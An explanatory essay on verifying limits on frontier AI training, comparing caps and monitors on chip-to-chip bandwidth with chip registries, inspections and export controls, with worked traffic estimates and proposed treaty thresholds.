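# Could frontier AI training be verified by monitoring the bandwidth between chips instead of counting chips?

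## What large training runs send between chips

Several research groups have proposed monitoring the interconnect between AI chips to check whether the owner of a large stock of them is training a new model. The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips, both within a server rack and between racks. Training a large model on thousands of chips moves terabytes over those links every few seconds. Running a finished model for users, called inference, moves very little data from one group of chips to another. A regulator or treaty partner could therefore measure or cap this traffic, either instead of or alongside the more familiar approach of counting chips and accounting for their use.

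A language model consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers arranged in layers. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the developer sets all the weights using a large body of data. This stage involves the most communication between chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for verifying rules on training, describes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months to update the weights thousands or millions of times. Each update is one training step, and every step follows the same routine.

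### One training step

A step begins with a batch of text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words stored as numbers. In the forward pass, the chips run the tokens through the model layer by layer to predict each next token. The software then compares the predictions with the real text and computes an error. In the backward pass, the chips work through the layers in reverse and calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which makes it about as large as the model. The chips use the gradient to adjust the weights and then start on the next batch.

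Training a single copy of the model on all the data would take far too long, so developers train many copies at once, each on different text. Each copy is called a replica and is held by one chip or a group of chips. Because the replicas process different text, they compute different gradients, and they would drift apart if each applied only its own. At the end of each step, an operation called an all-reduce therefore averages the gradients across all replicas and gives every replica the result.

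The volume of this exchange depends on the size of the model. Each replica must at least send its whole gradient once and receive the average once, as it would if a central server did all the averaging. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this minimum in its estimates. Real clusters often pass pieces of the gradient around a ring of chips instead, which moves more data in total but spreads the load. According to *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026), each of N participants in the ring moves 2 × (N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, which is nearly twice the gradient when N is large.

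No chip can start the next step early. Meta (2026), which runs clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, notes that the slowest transfer limits the speed of the entire job. A delay on a single link can leave thousands of expensive chips idle, so operators pay for links much faster than average traffic would seem to justify.

### Three ways to split the work

In data parallelism, replicas of a model train on different text and exchange gradients over the links between chips. Developers also divide the largest models among chips, because a replica is too big to fit on one. A model with 671 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 1.3 TB, while the newest NVIDIA chip has 288 GB of memory.

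Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips. Each chip has only part of the layer's output, so the chips must exchange these intermediate results, called activations, before they can continue. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) counts four all-reduce operations for every layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models. A hundred-layer model would need four hundred in each step, and chips would have to wait for each one. Tensor parallelism therefore has the strictest timing requirements of the three, and designers try to keep it among chips that sit close together.

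In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers. The first group of chips passes the activations for each token to the second group, and in the backward pass the gradients for those activations return. The traffic depends on the number of tokens and hardly at all on the number of weights. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for one token at the boundary between two layers are 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, or about 33 KB, and the gradients sent back are the same size. The token itself fits in 17 bits. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a pipeline stretched across groups of chips would still send at least a thousand times more than inference does. This margin is much narrower than the one for data parallelism, so a bandwidth limit based only on data-parallel gradients could be too high to rule out pipeline training.

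Large runs combine all three. For most of its pretraining, Llama 3.1 405B used 128 NVIDIA H100 chips per replica. Each replica processed about 131,000 tokens of a batch of about 16 million, which implies roughly 120 replicas. Activations moved between chips within each replica, and gradients moved between replicas.

Inference also needs the first kind of traffic. A model too big for one chip is just as big when it serves users, so the chips that hold a copy must still exchange activations quickly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) point out in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a prototype that Scher supervised, that training and inference both involve heavy communication among dozens or low hundreds of chips. But during inference, copies have no reason to contact each other, because each answers its own requests independently. Training and inference therefore differ only in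 the traffic on links that leave the group, and a meter inside the rack would record heavy traffic in both cases.

### The networks inside a data centre

The physical layout follows these patterns fairly closely. The fastest links join chips within a rack. NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin system has 72 chips per rack, and NVIDIA lists link bandwidth of 3 TB/s for each chip and 216 TB/s for the rack. Each chip has 0.45 TB/s to outside networks counting both directions, or about 225 GB/s each way. The drop is steeper for Google's pretraining chip, the TPU 8t. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports speeds equal to 2.4 TB/s per chip within the group of chips joined by fast links and 50 GB/s beyond it.

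Beyond the rack, a data centre has two separate networks, which Meta (2024) describes in its own training clusters. The back-end network gives any two chips in the cluster a fast path to each other for training. The front-end network brings in training data and carries logs and checkpoints, the saved copies of a partly trained model. In a centre that serves users, it also carries requests and answers. Every training rack connects to both networks. Meta's engineers found that back-end traffic was very different from ordinary traffic, with few separate flows, repetitive patterns, and bursts lasting milliseconds in which a single flow could fill a link.

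This separation helps a verifier, since most of the traffic that marks pretraining has its own network. But Google's front-end network also joins multiple sites for very large training runs, according to Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*, so a meter on the back-end network alone would miss some gradient traffic. Meta now counts inference among the uses that depend on fast links between chips, because a single large model may be spread over many chips.

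Proposals for limiting the interconnect apply the limit to pods. A pod is a group of chips with fast links to each other that a rule or a design treats as one unit. It is often one rack but can be much bigger. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives 9,600 chips for Google's largest training pod and about 1,000 for the pod of its sister chip, the TPU 8i, designed for serving. A limit on the traffic between pods constrains an owner of 72-chip racks far more than an owner of 9,600-chip pods, who could run a substantial training job without sending gradients between pods.

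### A worked comparison

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate how much data one group of chips would send in each case, using DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion weights. For training, if each group holds one replica and exchanges its full gradient at every step, then at two bytes per value it sends 671 billion × 2 = 1.342 TB per step. With a step of ten seconds, the group must send an average of 134 GB per second and receive as much, or roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second each way.

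Suppose a rack of 72 chips runs inference on the same model at 10,000 tokens per second per chip, about the top of the range that the research firm SemiAnalysis has measured. The rack then handles 720,000 tokens per second, or 1.44 MB/s at two bytes per token. The training figure is about 93,000 times larger.

Two years earlier, Scher and Thiergart made the same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B and found a gap of about 1.5 million.

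| | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient per step | 1.342 TB | 812 GB |
| Time per step | 10 s | 6.2 s |
| Training traffic, each way | 134 GB/s | 131 GB/s |
| Chips in the group | 72 | 128 |
| Tokens per second per chip in inference | 10,000 | about 310 |
| Inference traffic | 1.4 MB/s | 85 KB/s |
| Training traffic divided by inference traffic | about 93,000 | about 1.5 million |

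The training traffic is almost the same in both columns. Nearly all of the difference comes from inference, because the later estimate assumes about thirty times as many tokens per chip. The two columns use different models and hardware, so the difference doesn't measure a trend, but it does show the direction of change. As serving gets faster, each rack produces more tokens, and a cap that leaves room for inference has to rise too.

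The comparison depends on several assumptions. The ten-second step is a round number, and halving it would double the training traffic. The token figure covers only text, and images or video take more bytes. The inference figure excludes the single inward transfer of 1.3 TB when the operator loads the model onto the rack. Most important, the training figure assumes that replicas exchange complete, uncompressed gradients at every step. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo avoid this by having replicas train alone for many steps and synchronise rarely. Errors in the other assumptions matter less, since training would still send about 900 times as much data as inference if the step were ten times longer and inference ten times faster than assumed.

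If the 72-chip group could send no more than its inference traffic, one exchange of gradients would take almost eleven days, whereas a whole step of an ordinary run takes ten seconds. Over a Vera Rubin rack's actual links, sending the gradient once would take less than a tenth of a second, since each chip carries only 1/72 of it. In practice, the 134 GB/s average comes from a short, intense burst followed by a long period with no traffic.

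Training runs vary a good deal in how much they slow down at speeds between these extremes. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) recorded the communication of real workloads and modelled how each would perform on slower networks. With links of 2.5 GB/s, a training step for a Llama model with 70 billion weights took nearly thirty times longer than at the baseline speed. Bandwidth had almost no effect on training xAI's Grok-1, which has 314 billion weights, on 4,096 chips, because calculation took up most of the running time. It also had little effect on inference with a small model. Even the slowest links in the model ran at 1.25 GB/s per connection, hundreds of times the traffic of an entire rack serving text. The Grok-1 result seems to count against the claim that training needs fast links, but the study, which is relevant to how much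 network a company should buy, leaves open what happens to Grok-1 at a few megabytes per second.

### Who would check, and what they would check

In Shavit's design, a prover owns the chips and claims to follow a rule, and a verifier checks the claim. Within a country, the prover may be a company and the verifier a regulator; between countries, each government may play both parts. Shavit assumes that the prover might gain by cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. The verifier therefore only needs to make violations hard to hide, or make hiding them so slow and expensive that it isn't worthwhile.

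Training attracts this attention because it produces new capabilities. Rival companies or states may all prefer to go slowly with a dangerous kind of model but race anyway, because none can see whether the others have slowed down. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that reliable assurance about what others are doing would weaken that pressure. Few governments would sign an agreement that required them to switch off inference, which is how existing models earn money and do useful work. An agreement that pauses large training runs while ordinary services continue therefore needs some way to distinguish training from inference.

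It is hard to tell from the chips alone whether a data center is training models or serving them. Google now sells one design for pretraining and another for serving, but Gupta and Mugazambi say that both support every stage from training to use. A hall of accelerators also looks the same from the outside whichever job it is doing.

The most common type of rule sets a threshold on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run. O'Gara and colleagues cite a US executive order that required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Scher and Thiergart treat such totals as a rough proxy for risk, chosen partly because a verifier can break a claimed total into parts and check each one.

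The number of operations in a training run depends on how many chips it uses and for how long. A Vera Rubin chip performs at most 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on two-byte numbers, so 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 chips 29 days, or a single 72-chip rack eleven years. One-byte arithmetic is more than four times faster and would cut the rack's time to about two and a half years. Real runs are slower than these peak speeds. To confirm that a prover stayed under the threshold, a verifier has to know how many chips the prover has, how many chip-hours went into training, and whether those chip-hours went into one model or several, because the threshold applies to each model separately.

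Counting chips settles the first of these directly and sets an upper limit on the rest. If that limit is high, as it is for any company with a large business serving users, the verifier must also work out what the chips were used for. In a method Scher and Thiergart describe, the prover keeps a register of its work, the verifier checks a sample of the entries by re-running them, and both parties establish that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. This requires extensive access to the prover's models and data, or a computing facility that both sides trust.

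Chips can train the same model together only if they share what they have learned, which in ordinary pretraining means exchanging gradients. If pods cannot exchange gradients with each other at a useful speed, a hall of 10,000 chips amounts to about 140 separate racks, each of which would take years to reach the threshold. A verifier can learn this without seeing the prover's code. It is unclear whether traffic between pods is a better signal of a large training run than the number of chips when the prover has an incentive to keep that traffic small.

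## The case for capping and monitoring the links

Supporters of interconnect limits want to cap the data that may enter or leave each of the prover's pods, at a level high enough for inference but too low for large training runs. The verifier would then have to confirm that the cap covers every link and that nobody has tampered with it, instead of guessing from the traffic what the chips are doing.

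### Why a capped site could not pretrain at scale

A frontier pretraining run needs far more chips than an ordinary pod holds, so the pods have to exchange gradients. A cap of a few megabytes per second would cut the 134 GB/s of the DeepSeek-R1 example by a factor of tens of thousands.

Scher and Thiergart consider whether the prover could avoid synchronizing gradients between pods by splitting one model across them as a pipeline. In their example, the prover claims to be serving users with 128 pods of 128 H100s, but each pod actually holds some of the layers of one enormous model. Each pod is allowed to send up to 125 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart assume unusually narrow layers, so that the activations for a token take up 10 KB and the pipeline can move 12.5 tokens per second. If the prover could compress the activations a hundredfold, it would reach 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times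 slower than the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

That comparison overstates the cap's effect. A model 128 times as deep as Llama needs roughly 128 times as much computation per token, so the same chips would train it at only about 21,000 tokens per second even without a cap. The cap therefore slows training by a factor of about 1,700 without compression and 17 with it.

Inference can run under the cap because a pod that serves text sends little data. However, some operators move KV caches between racks. These caches store intermediate results so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word, and they can be large. Those operators would probably have to rewrite their serving software to keep each cache within its pod.

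The verifier can check the links without learning what passes through them. A limiter only counts bytes, so the prover can encrypt everything, and nobody outside the company needs to see its code, weights or users' prompts. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors and security cameras could confirm the arrangement, but they add that the verifier must also make sure the pods have no other way to communicate, such as a hidden device inside a server.

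If all this holds, an owner whose pods all sit behind the cap can show that it isn't pretraining a large model, whatever software it runs. Other signals are easier to disguise. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip that works at 40% of its capacity in training and 20% in inference. A prover that slowed its training to resemble inference would take twice as long, and a government determined to cheat might well accept that delay. Scher and Thiergart aim for interconnect limits that would make a run take 100 times as long.

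David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that governments that agreed to stop training today would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Tools that can confirm what a site is doing would help after the pause had begun, by letting the site reopen.

### Cost, privacy and speed

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who built a software prototype in July 2026, estimate that installing monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks, with no new equipment and no changes to the prover's core code. The verifier would receive only traffic volumes and flows. These might reveal something about the models, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin think the parties could easily deal with that. They also like that the idea is easy to explain to people without technical training, which could help build political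 support. A company could begin by reporting its own traffic voluntarily, and a regulator could later make the reports compulsory and check them. AI companies already have some experience with similar controls. Anthropic, for example, limits outgoing bandwidth to make its model weights harder to steal.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* compares a cap with replay, the re-running of a sample of declared work. AI chips don't always produce identical results from identical inputs, so replay would require developers to redesign their software to remove the differences. It would also require extra chips for the re-runs and a facility that both sides trust to handle secret weights and private conversations. A cap needs none of this and uses ordinary networking equipment. Lucid Computing accepts that replay gives stronger guarantees, especially against entirely new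 training methods and models smaller than the current frontier.

The cheapest version is not the most trustworthy, though. In the software prototype, the prover's own machines measure the traffic and write the reports, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a prover could trivially fake. Lucid Computing would add cameras, custom server enclosures, random inspections and countermeasures against wireless equipment. Inspectors would have to open the machines at least once to look for undeclared network parts.

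This needn't be expensive compared with a data centre. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the site. Taps copy traffic for inspection, which is harder than limiting it. But a cap on pods needs equipment inside the building, where there are far more links to cover, and Cankaya expects that taps there would have to be phased in.

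Developers would also have to change how they run models and experiments. Under Lucid Computing's design, a pod may only receive requests and return answers. To search the web or run a program, a model has to send a short instruction to software outside the pod, which does the work and returns the result as a new request. Lucid calls this the most burdensome requirement and thinks companies could meet it with modest re-engineering for ordinary services. Researchers would lose more, since interactive debugging, fine-tuning and custom low-level code would have to move out of the pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that experiments account for a significant share of chip use, so a company that capped all its pods would give up much more than its largest training runs.

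### Limits inside the chip

The earliest version of the idea builds the limit into the hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace it to Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND, who proposed a "Fixed Set" in January 2024. This is a small group of chips with fast links to each other that the owner cannot easily connect to any other chips. Because the limit is built in, it works in any building, and the verifier doesn't have to trace cables as long as the owner cannot alter the hardware.

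A fixed group is hard to size well. Models keep growing, so a group that comfortably serves today's largest model may be too small for the next one, while a much bigger group could do a good deal of training by itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap, which could change with models and training methods.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could enforce many different rules. A guarantee processor sits with the AI chip inside a secure enclosure and checks that the chip's work complies with rules the parties can update later. One design puts this processor's job in the network interface controller, which connects the chip to the network, so the check sits on the path that gradients have to take. Another uses encryption to control which chips can form a cluster. In the paper's worked example, the hardware counts the operations that many chips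 perform together, so it could also serve a regulator who prefers to measure compute.

Limits built into new hardware do not affect the many chips already in use. According to Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Google alone had computing power equal to roughly 3 million Nvidia H100s in late 2025. The designs in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore matter most where they can be added to existing machines through extra parts, firmware or software. A limit in firmware or software is presumably easier for the owner to defeat than one in the chip itself.

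### Removing the back-end network

Unplugging cables is much quicker. Clymer suggests disconnecting the high-speed links between racks, which carry about 400 GB/s, and replacing them with copper connections at ordinary internet speeds of perhaps 100 MB/s. Clymer thinks governments could do this securely if they had a year to prepare. An inspector can see whether a cable is there, and an owner would have to put back a great many cables to secretly restore the network.

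The most prominent proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 to recommend what governments should do. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would convert existing data centres into sites that can only run inference, partly by physically removing the back-end network. A follow-up post lists the capacity to do this conversion among the most important things to build, and parts of the work have begun.

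Removing the back-end network would probably slow training very little on its own. The front-end network has to stay because it carries users' requests, and it is also fast. A commentary on Plan A very roughly estimates bandwidth per rack at 4 TB/s for the back-end network and 1 TB/s for the front-end. At 1 TB/s, a gradient of 1.342 TB would leave the rack in less than two seconds, well within a ten-second training step. The front-end network therefore needs a limit as well, and that limit would cause most of the slowdown. Removing the back-end network helps by leaving the verifier only one network to monitor.

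The proposal could also accommodate operators who can't keep their KV caches within one rack. They could keep fast links within groups of a few racks and remove the fast links between groups. Each group would then be a larger pod, able to do more training before it reached the limit.

### Rate limiters at the edge of the pod

Scher and Thiergart's design and Lucid Computing's both put a device on the link between each pod and the rest of the data centre to hold traffic below a set rate. Lucid's limiter averages traffic over a minute, so a pod may send a brief burst as long as the total for the minute stays under the cap. If neither side trusts the other's equipment, each can supply a limiter and the operator can connect the two in series. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design has prototyped a limit on single trays of chips within a rack, using programmable network cards.

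A hard limit on bandwidth has an advantage over a meter that only raises alarms, because the limit applies all the time. The monitor in the software prototype takes a reading every 15 seconds and can miss activity in between, but those gaps matter much less when a hard limit is in place.

Loading a model is awkward under any of these designs. At Scher and Thiergart's rate, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days. They suggest equipment that occasionally opens a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours, but leave the details to later work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the operator could first place the weights on a server trusted by the verifier, which would confirm that they belong to an approved model and then pass them to the pod at full speed. The verifier would have to guard either exception to the cap closely, because a connection that can load a model's weights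 could also carry a gradient, which is about the same size.

Scher and Thiergart rate the approach as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years. They would downgrade the existing links between pods and probably develop new equipment that can change its speed in a way both sides can verify.

### How high to set the cap

The proposed caps differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The table's last column gives the time a pod would need to send one full gradient for DeepSeek-R1 (1.342 TB) at each rate. An ordinary training step takes around ten seconds.

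| Cap, each way | Proposed by | Reasoning | Time to send one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s per rack | Clymer | Five times the text that an average Google rack takes in | 155 days |
| 125 KB/s per pod of 128 H100s | Scher and Thiergart | Just above text inference, and about 100 times below their estimate for low-communication training | 124 days |
| 1 MB/s per node | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Above all the inference jobs in their prototype, including images and video | 16 days |
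| 10 MB/s per rack | A commentary on Plan A | A few times the traffic of a rack serving text | 37 hours |
| 125 MB/s per rack | Lucid Computing | At least twice the heaviest mix of legitimate requests | 3 hours |

Clymer starts from the 480 trillion tokens that Google processed per month and spreads them over 3 million H100-equivalents, which fill 30,000 racks at about 100 per rack. That comes to about 6,200 tokens per second per rack, though the post misprints the figure as 12 billion. At a little over three bytes per token, this matches the 20 KB/s on which Clymer bases the cap. A summary table in the same post gives the cap as 100 Kb/s, in kilobits, which would be eight times lower than 100 KB/s and too low for that flow.

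An average over all of Google's chips is a poor guide to a busy rack because it includes chips that were training models or standing idle. The rack serving DeepSeek-R1 in the earlier comparison produces 1.44 MB/s, more than fourteen times Clymer's cap. It would also exceed Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB/s, which suited nodes of only two chips. They treat that limit as the verifier's opening proposal, and a prover that can show it needs more can negotiate a higher one.

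Lucid Computing instead estimates the most traffic a rack could handle at full speed. Its pod is a rack of 72 chips serving a model with 6 trillion weights, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Such a rack could read at most 450,000 tokens of input per second, which is 1.8 MB/s of text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with a generous allowance for encryption and formatting. Images need many more bytes per token, so requests full of them could bring the total to between 30 and 60 MB/s. Text output is smaller, at 1 to 2 MB/s. A cap of 125 MB/s is at least twice the highest of these estimates, so a company that followed the rules should never notice it.

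An Anthropic model drafted this analysis for Lucid, and the 10 MB/s proposal relies on a chatbot's estimate of how much data a serving rack sends. Lucid's arithmetic is sound, but its inputs, such as the size of Claude Fable, are guesses about systems whose owners publish little.

The lowest and highest caps differ mostly because they allow for different kinds of traffic. Clymer's average rack takes in 20 KB/s, while Lucid's rack at full speed takes in 90 times as much text, and images multiply that again. Scher and Thiergart would leave most pods text-only and put those that handle images under additional oversight. The verifier could then keep the cap low almost everywhere, but a few pods would face more intrusive checks.

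Lucid Computing points out that its estimates of the slowdown shrink in proportion as the cap rises, so a cap ten times higher would slow training by only a tenth as much. But even a 125 MB/s cap would severely slow ordinary training, which exchanges a full gradient at every step. A ten-second step would take three hours, about 1,000 times longer.

Low-communication training uses up most of that margin. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could send 100 times less data per exchange and exchange data 100 times less often. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or about 13 MB/s for each pod. They call this adjustment rough and a large source of error. If it is right, their cap of 125 KB/s would still make the run about 100 times slower, but the 10 MB/s cap would hardly slow it and the 125 MB/s cap would not slow it at all. Lucid Computing therefore also relies on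 pods too small to hold a full training copy of a much larger model, and on a router that sends requests to pods at random so that they cannot easily cooperate.

Caps around 100 KB/s might stop low-communication training on their own, but they would be too low for a busy rack's inference traffic. Caps of 10 MB/s and above would not interfere with inference, but they would have to be combined with other restrictions to stop such training.

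### Chips that the cap doesn't cover

All these designs assume that the verifier already knows where the chips are. Lucid Computing limits its claims to declared data centres. Clymer doubts that a bandwidth cap alone would slow training much, partly because a country might keep about 5% of its chips in secret sites. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A depends on declarations and conversions that cover about 99% of the world's AI compute, and that many of the systems needed to check this do not yet exist. The AI Futures Project's own most optimistic estimate is that unmonitored compute could be as low as 0.1% of the total.

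The share of chips that are undeclared determines how much slowdown is worth imposing. If 1% are undeclared and the cap slows training on the rest by a factor of 100, the declared chips can contribute about as much to a secret run as the undeclared ones, and the owner keeps about 2% of its original training capacity. A cap ten times stricter would reduce that only to 1.1%. With 0.1% undeclared, a slowdown by a factor of 1,000 is still worthwhile. With 5% undeclared, even a cap that stopped all training on the declared chips would leave the owner 5% of its capacity, and a meter on the declared links would not detect training on the undeclared chips.

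## The case for counting chips

A bandwidth cap cannot be enforced on undeclared chips, so supporters of counting want governments to find the chips first. AI chips are physical goods made in a few factories. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each and need a great deal of electricity and cooling. A government can register them, check where they are and inspect them in person. Traffic between chips, by contrast, depends on the training algorithm, which a developer can change without buying or moving any hardware.

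Some researchers support both approaches. Scher, who designed an interconnect limit with Thiergart in 2024, also led the strictest published plan for registering chips a year later.

### From the factory to the register

Shavit set out the basic method in 2023. At that time, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the sizes that efficient training chips need. A group of governments could monitor the key machines in those plants, for example with continuous video, and count the wafers produced. The wafers then go to a larger number of companies that cut and package them, so every handover needs a record. If chips go missing, the last recorded holder is responsible for them. A directory lists each chip's unique ID and owner, and it needs an update whenever a chip changes hands or breaks.

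Even fewer companies control the top of the supply chain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Only ASML sells the lithography machines needed to print them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use. China's growing domestic industry is an exception that a register would also have to cover.

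### Inspecting a sample

Owners could still lie about what they hold, so Shavit proposes random inspections. An inspector checks that a chip's serial number matches the directory, that the owner still has the chip and that nobody has tampered with it. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage and logs a short digital fingerprint of them, which the inspector reads. The owner must later provide records of the training that led to those weights, and the verifier re-runs parts of it on a cluster that both sides trust.

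The number of inspections depends on how much of the owner's stock a forbidden run would occupy. Suppose the run needs H operations and lasts a year, and each chip performs A operations in that time. The run occupies H/A chips, so a chip picked at random from a stock of C belongs to the run with probability H/(A × C). Shavit multiplies this by 0.95, the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one copy of the weights in the past 30 days if it does so every ten days on average. If q is the result, the verifier has a 90% chance of catching at least one chip after

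ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − q)

inspections a year. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year, and in a stock of 10 million chips the verifier would need about 6,000 inspections to catch it. A run the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, would occupy only ten chips and require 2.4 million.

The method therefore works best against the largest runs. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor the world for runs of 10²⁵ operations, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A copy of the weights is evidence of a violation only if the run had already passed the limit when the chip saved it. The calculation therefore covers runs that go to twice the limit, and a verifier who wants to catch smaller violations has to set the limit lower.

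### A register of every cluster above 16 chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To make those limits enforceable, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Each country would submit a register listing the number of its chips, their locations, types and serial numbers, and how they are connected, and would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

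The number 16 follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in one-byte arithmetic would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Domestic authorities would have to find the smaller groups through sales records, interviews with technicians and tips.

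Future chips could help by reporting where they are. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, also of MIRI, recommends a method that Brass and Aarne proposed. A server in a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 km away. The owner can't speed up a reply, so a chip in a distant secret site cannot pass for one in a declared hall unless somebody has extracted its key. Most chips now in use cannot do this. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for developing on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state, so inspectors would have to check chips' locations themselves in the meantime.

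With a register, the verifier can do the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe. The accounting has to be very precise if the limit is low. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations a year at their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A secret run of 10²⁴ operations would use only 0.3% of that, while one of 10²⁶ would use about a third and be much harder to hide in the records.

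### Link speed in US rules

Supporters of counting can point to the US government's experience with rules based on link speed. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the controls applied to chips that could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions and excluding memory. The chips also had to exceed a computing performance threshold. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* describes lighter controls on chips with links of 150 GB/s or modest computing power.

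Because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the links between chips without reducing their computing speed. The H800, which it made for the Chinese market, had 400 GB/s links, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Scher and colleagues estimate that this training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit in their draft treaty.

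A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The National Law Review reported that the Bureau dropped link speed and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which relates performance to the size of the chip. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Export Compliance Daily quoted the Bureau as saying that chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI. The H800 scores more than three times the new performance threshold.

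Some export controls still depend on link speed. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth.

Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order with the 10²⁶ reporting threshold, also required companies to report large computing clusters. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) and had a network faster than 12.5 GB/s. The Bureau's 2024 proposed rule to implement the order raised the link speed to 37.5 GB/s, the figure Rahman gives for both the order and the proposal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Bureau finished the rule. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, both in force, set their thresholds at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ total operations and do not mention link speed.

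The H800 is weaker evidence against interconnect limits than it first appears. At 400 GB/s, one H800 could exchange data about 3,000 times as fast as the loosest cap in the previous section would allow for an entire rack. The export rule also applied only to the chip's own links, so buyers could build any network they liked between servers. The H800 does show that a company will redesign its products to fit a rule's numerical limit. The executive order is even weaker evidence, since it ended before anyone could find out whether its link-speed test worked.

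The MIRI draft treaty itself also contains a link-speed test. Chips in separate places count as one cluster if the links between their servers add up to more than 3.1 GB/s. Scher and colleagues chose that speed because it is faster than ordinary internet connections and slower than the networks in AI data centres. But Rahman's simulator, which extrapolates from published experiments with low-communication training, suggests that small groups of chips could train large models together over links of 12.5 MB/s, about 1/250 of the treaty's threshold. The draft also covers chips that work together over links of any speed, so such a run would still be illegal, but an inspector who found one small group might be unable to prove it belonged to a larger network.

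Better algorithms weaken chip counting too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year, so the verifier would have to watch ever smaller clusters. They would therefore also ban much AI research, though they admit such bans are normally a bad idea. Still, at that rate it takes more than six years to reduce the required chips by a factor of 1,000. Low-communication training has promised a reduction of that size in traffic within a few years, so supporters of counting can reasonably claim that their measure is more stable.

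### Which countermeasures work

Rahman assesses six ways to stop developers from training a large model on many small groups of chips spread around a country.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
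| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration above 1,280 GB of chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

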